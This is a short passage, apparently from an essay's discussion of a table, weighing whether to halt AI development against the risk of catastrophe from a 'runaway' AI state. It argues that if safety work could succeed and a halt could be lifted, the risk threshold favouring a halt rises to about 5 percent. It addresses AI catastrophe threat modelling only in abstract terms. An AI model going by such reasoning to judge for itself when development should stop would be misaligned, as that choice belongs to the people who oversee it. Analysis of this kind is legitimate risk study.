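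The bottom rows also assume that nobody can ever make AI safe in the runaway state, so stopping there means giving up AI's benefits permanently. If safety work instead had an even chance of making development safe, and the halt could be lifted, a catastrophe would destroy that chance as well as what people already have. With h at 100 percent, the value of r below which halting is better would then rise from a fraction of 1 percent to about 5 percent in both rows.
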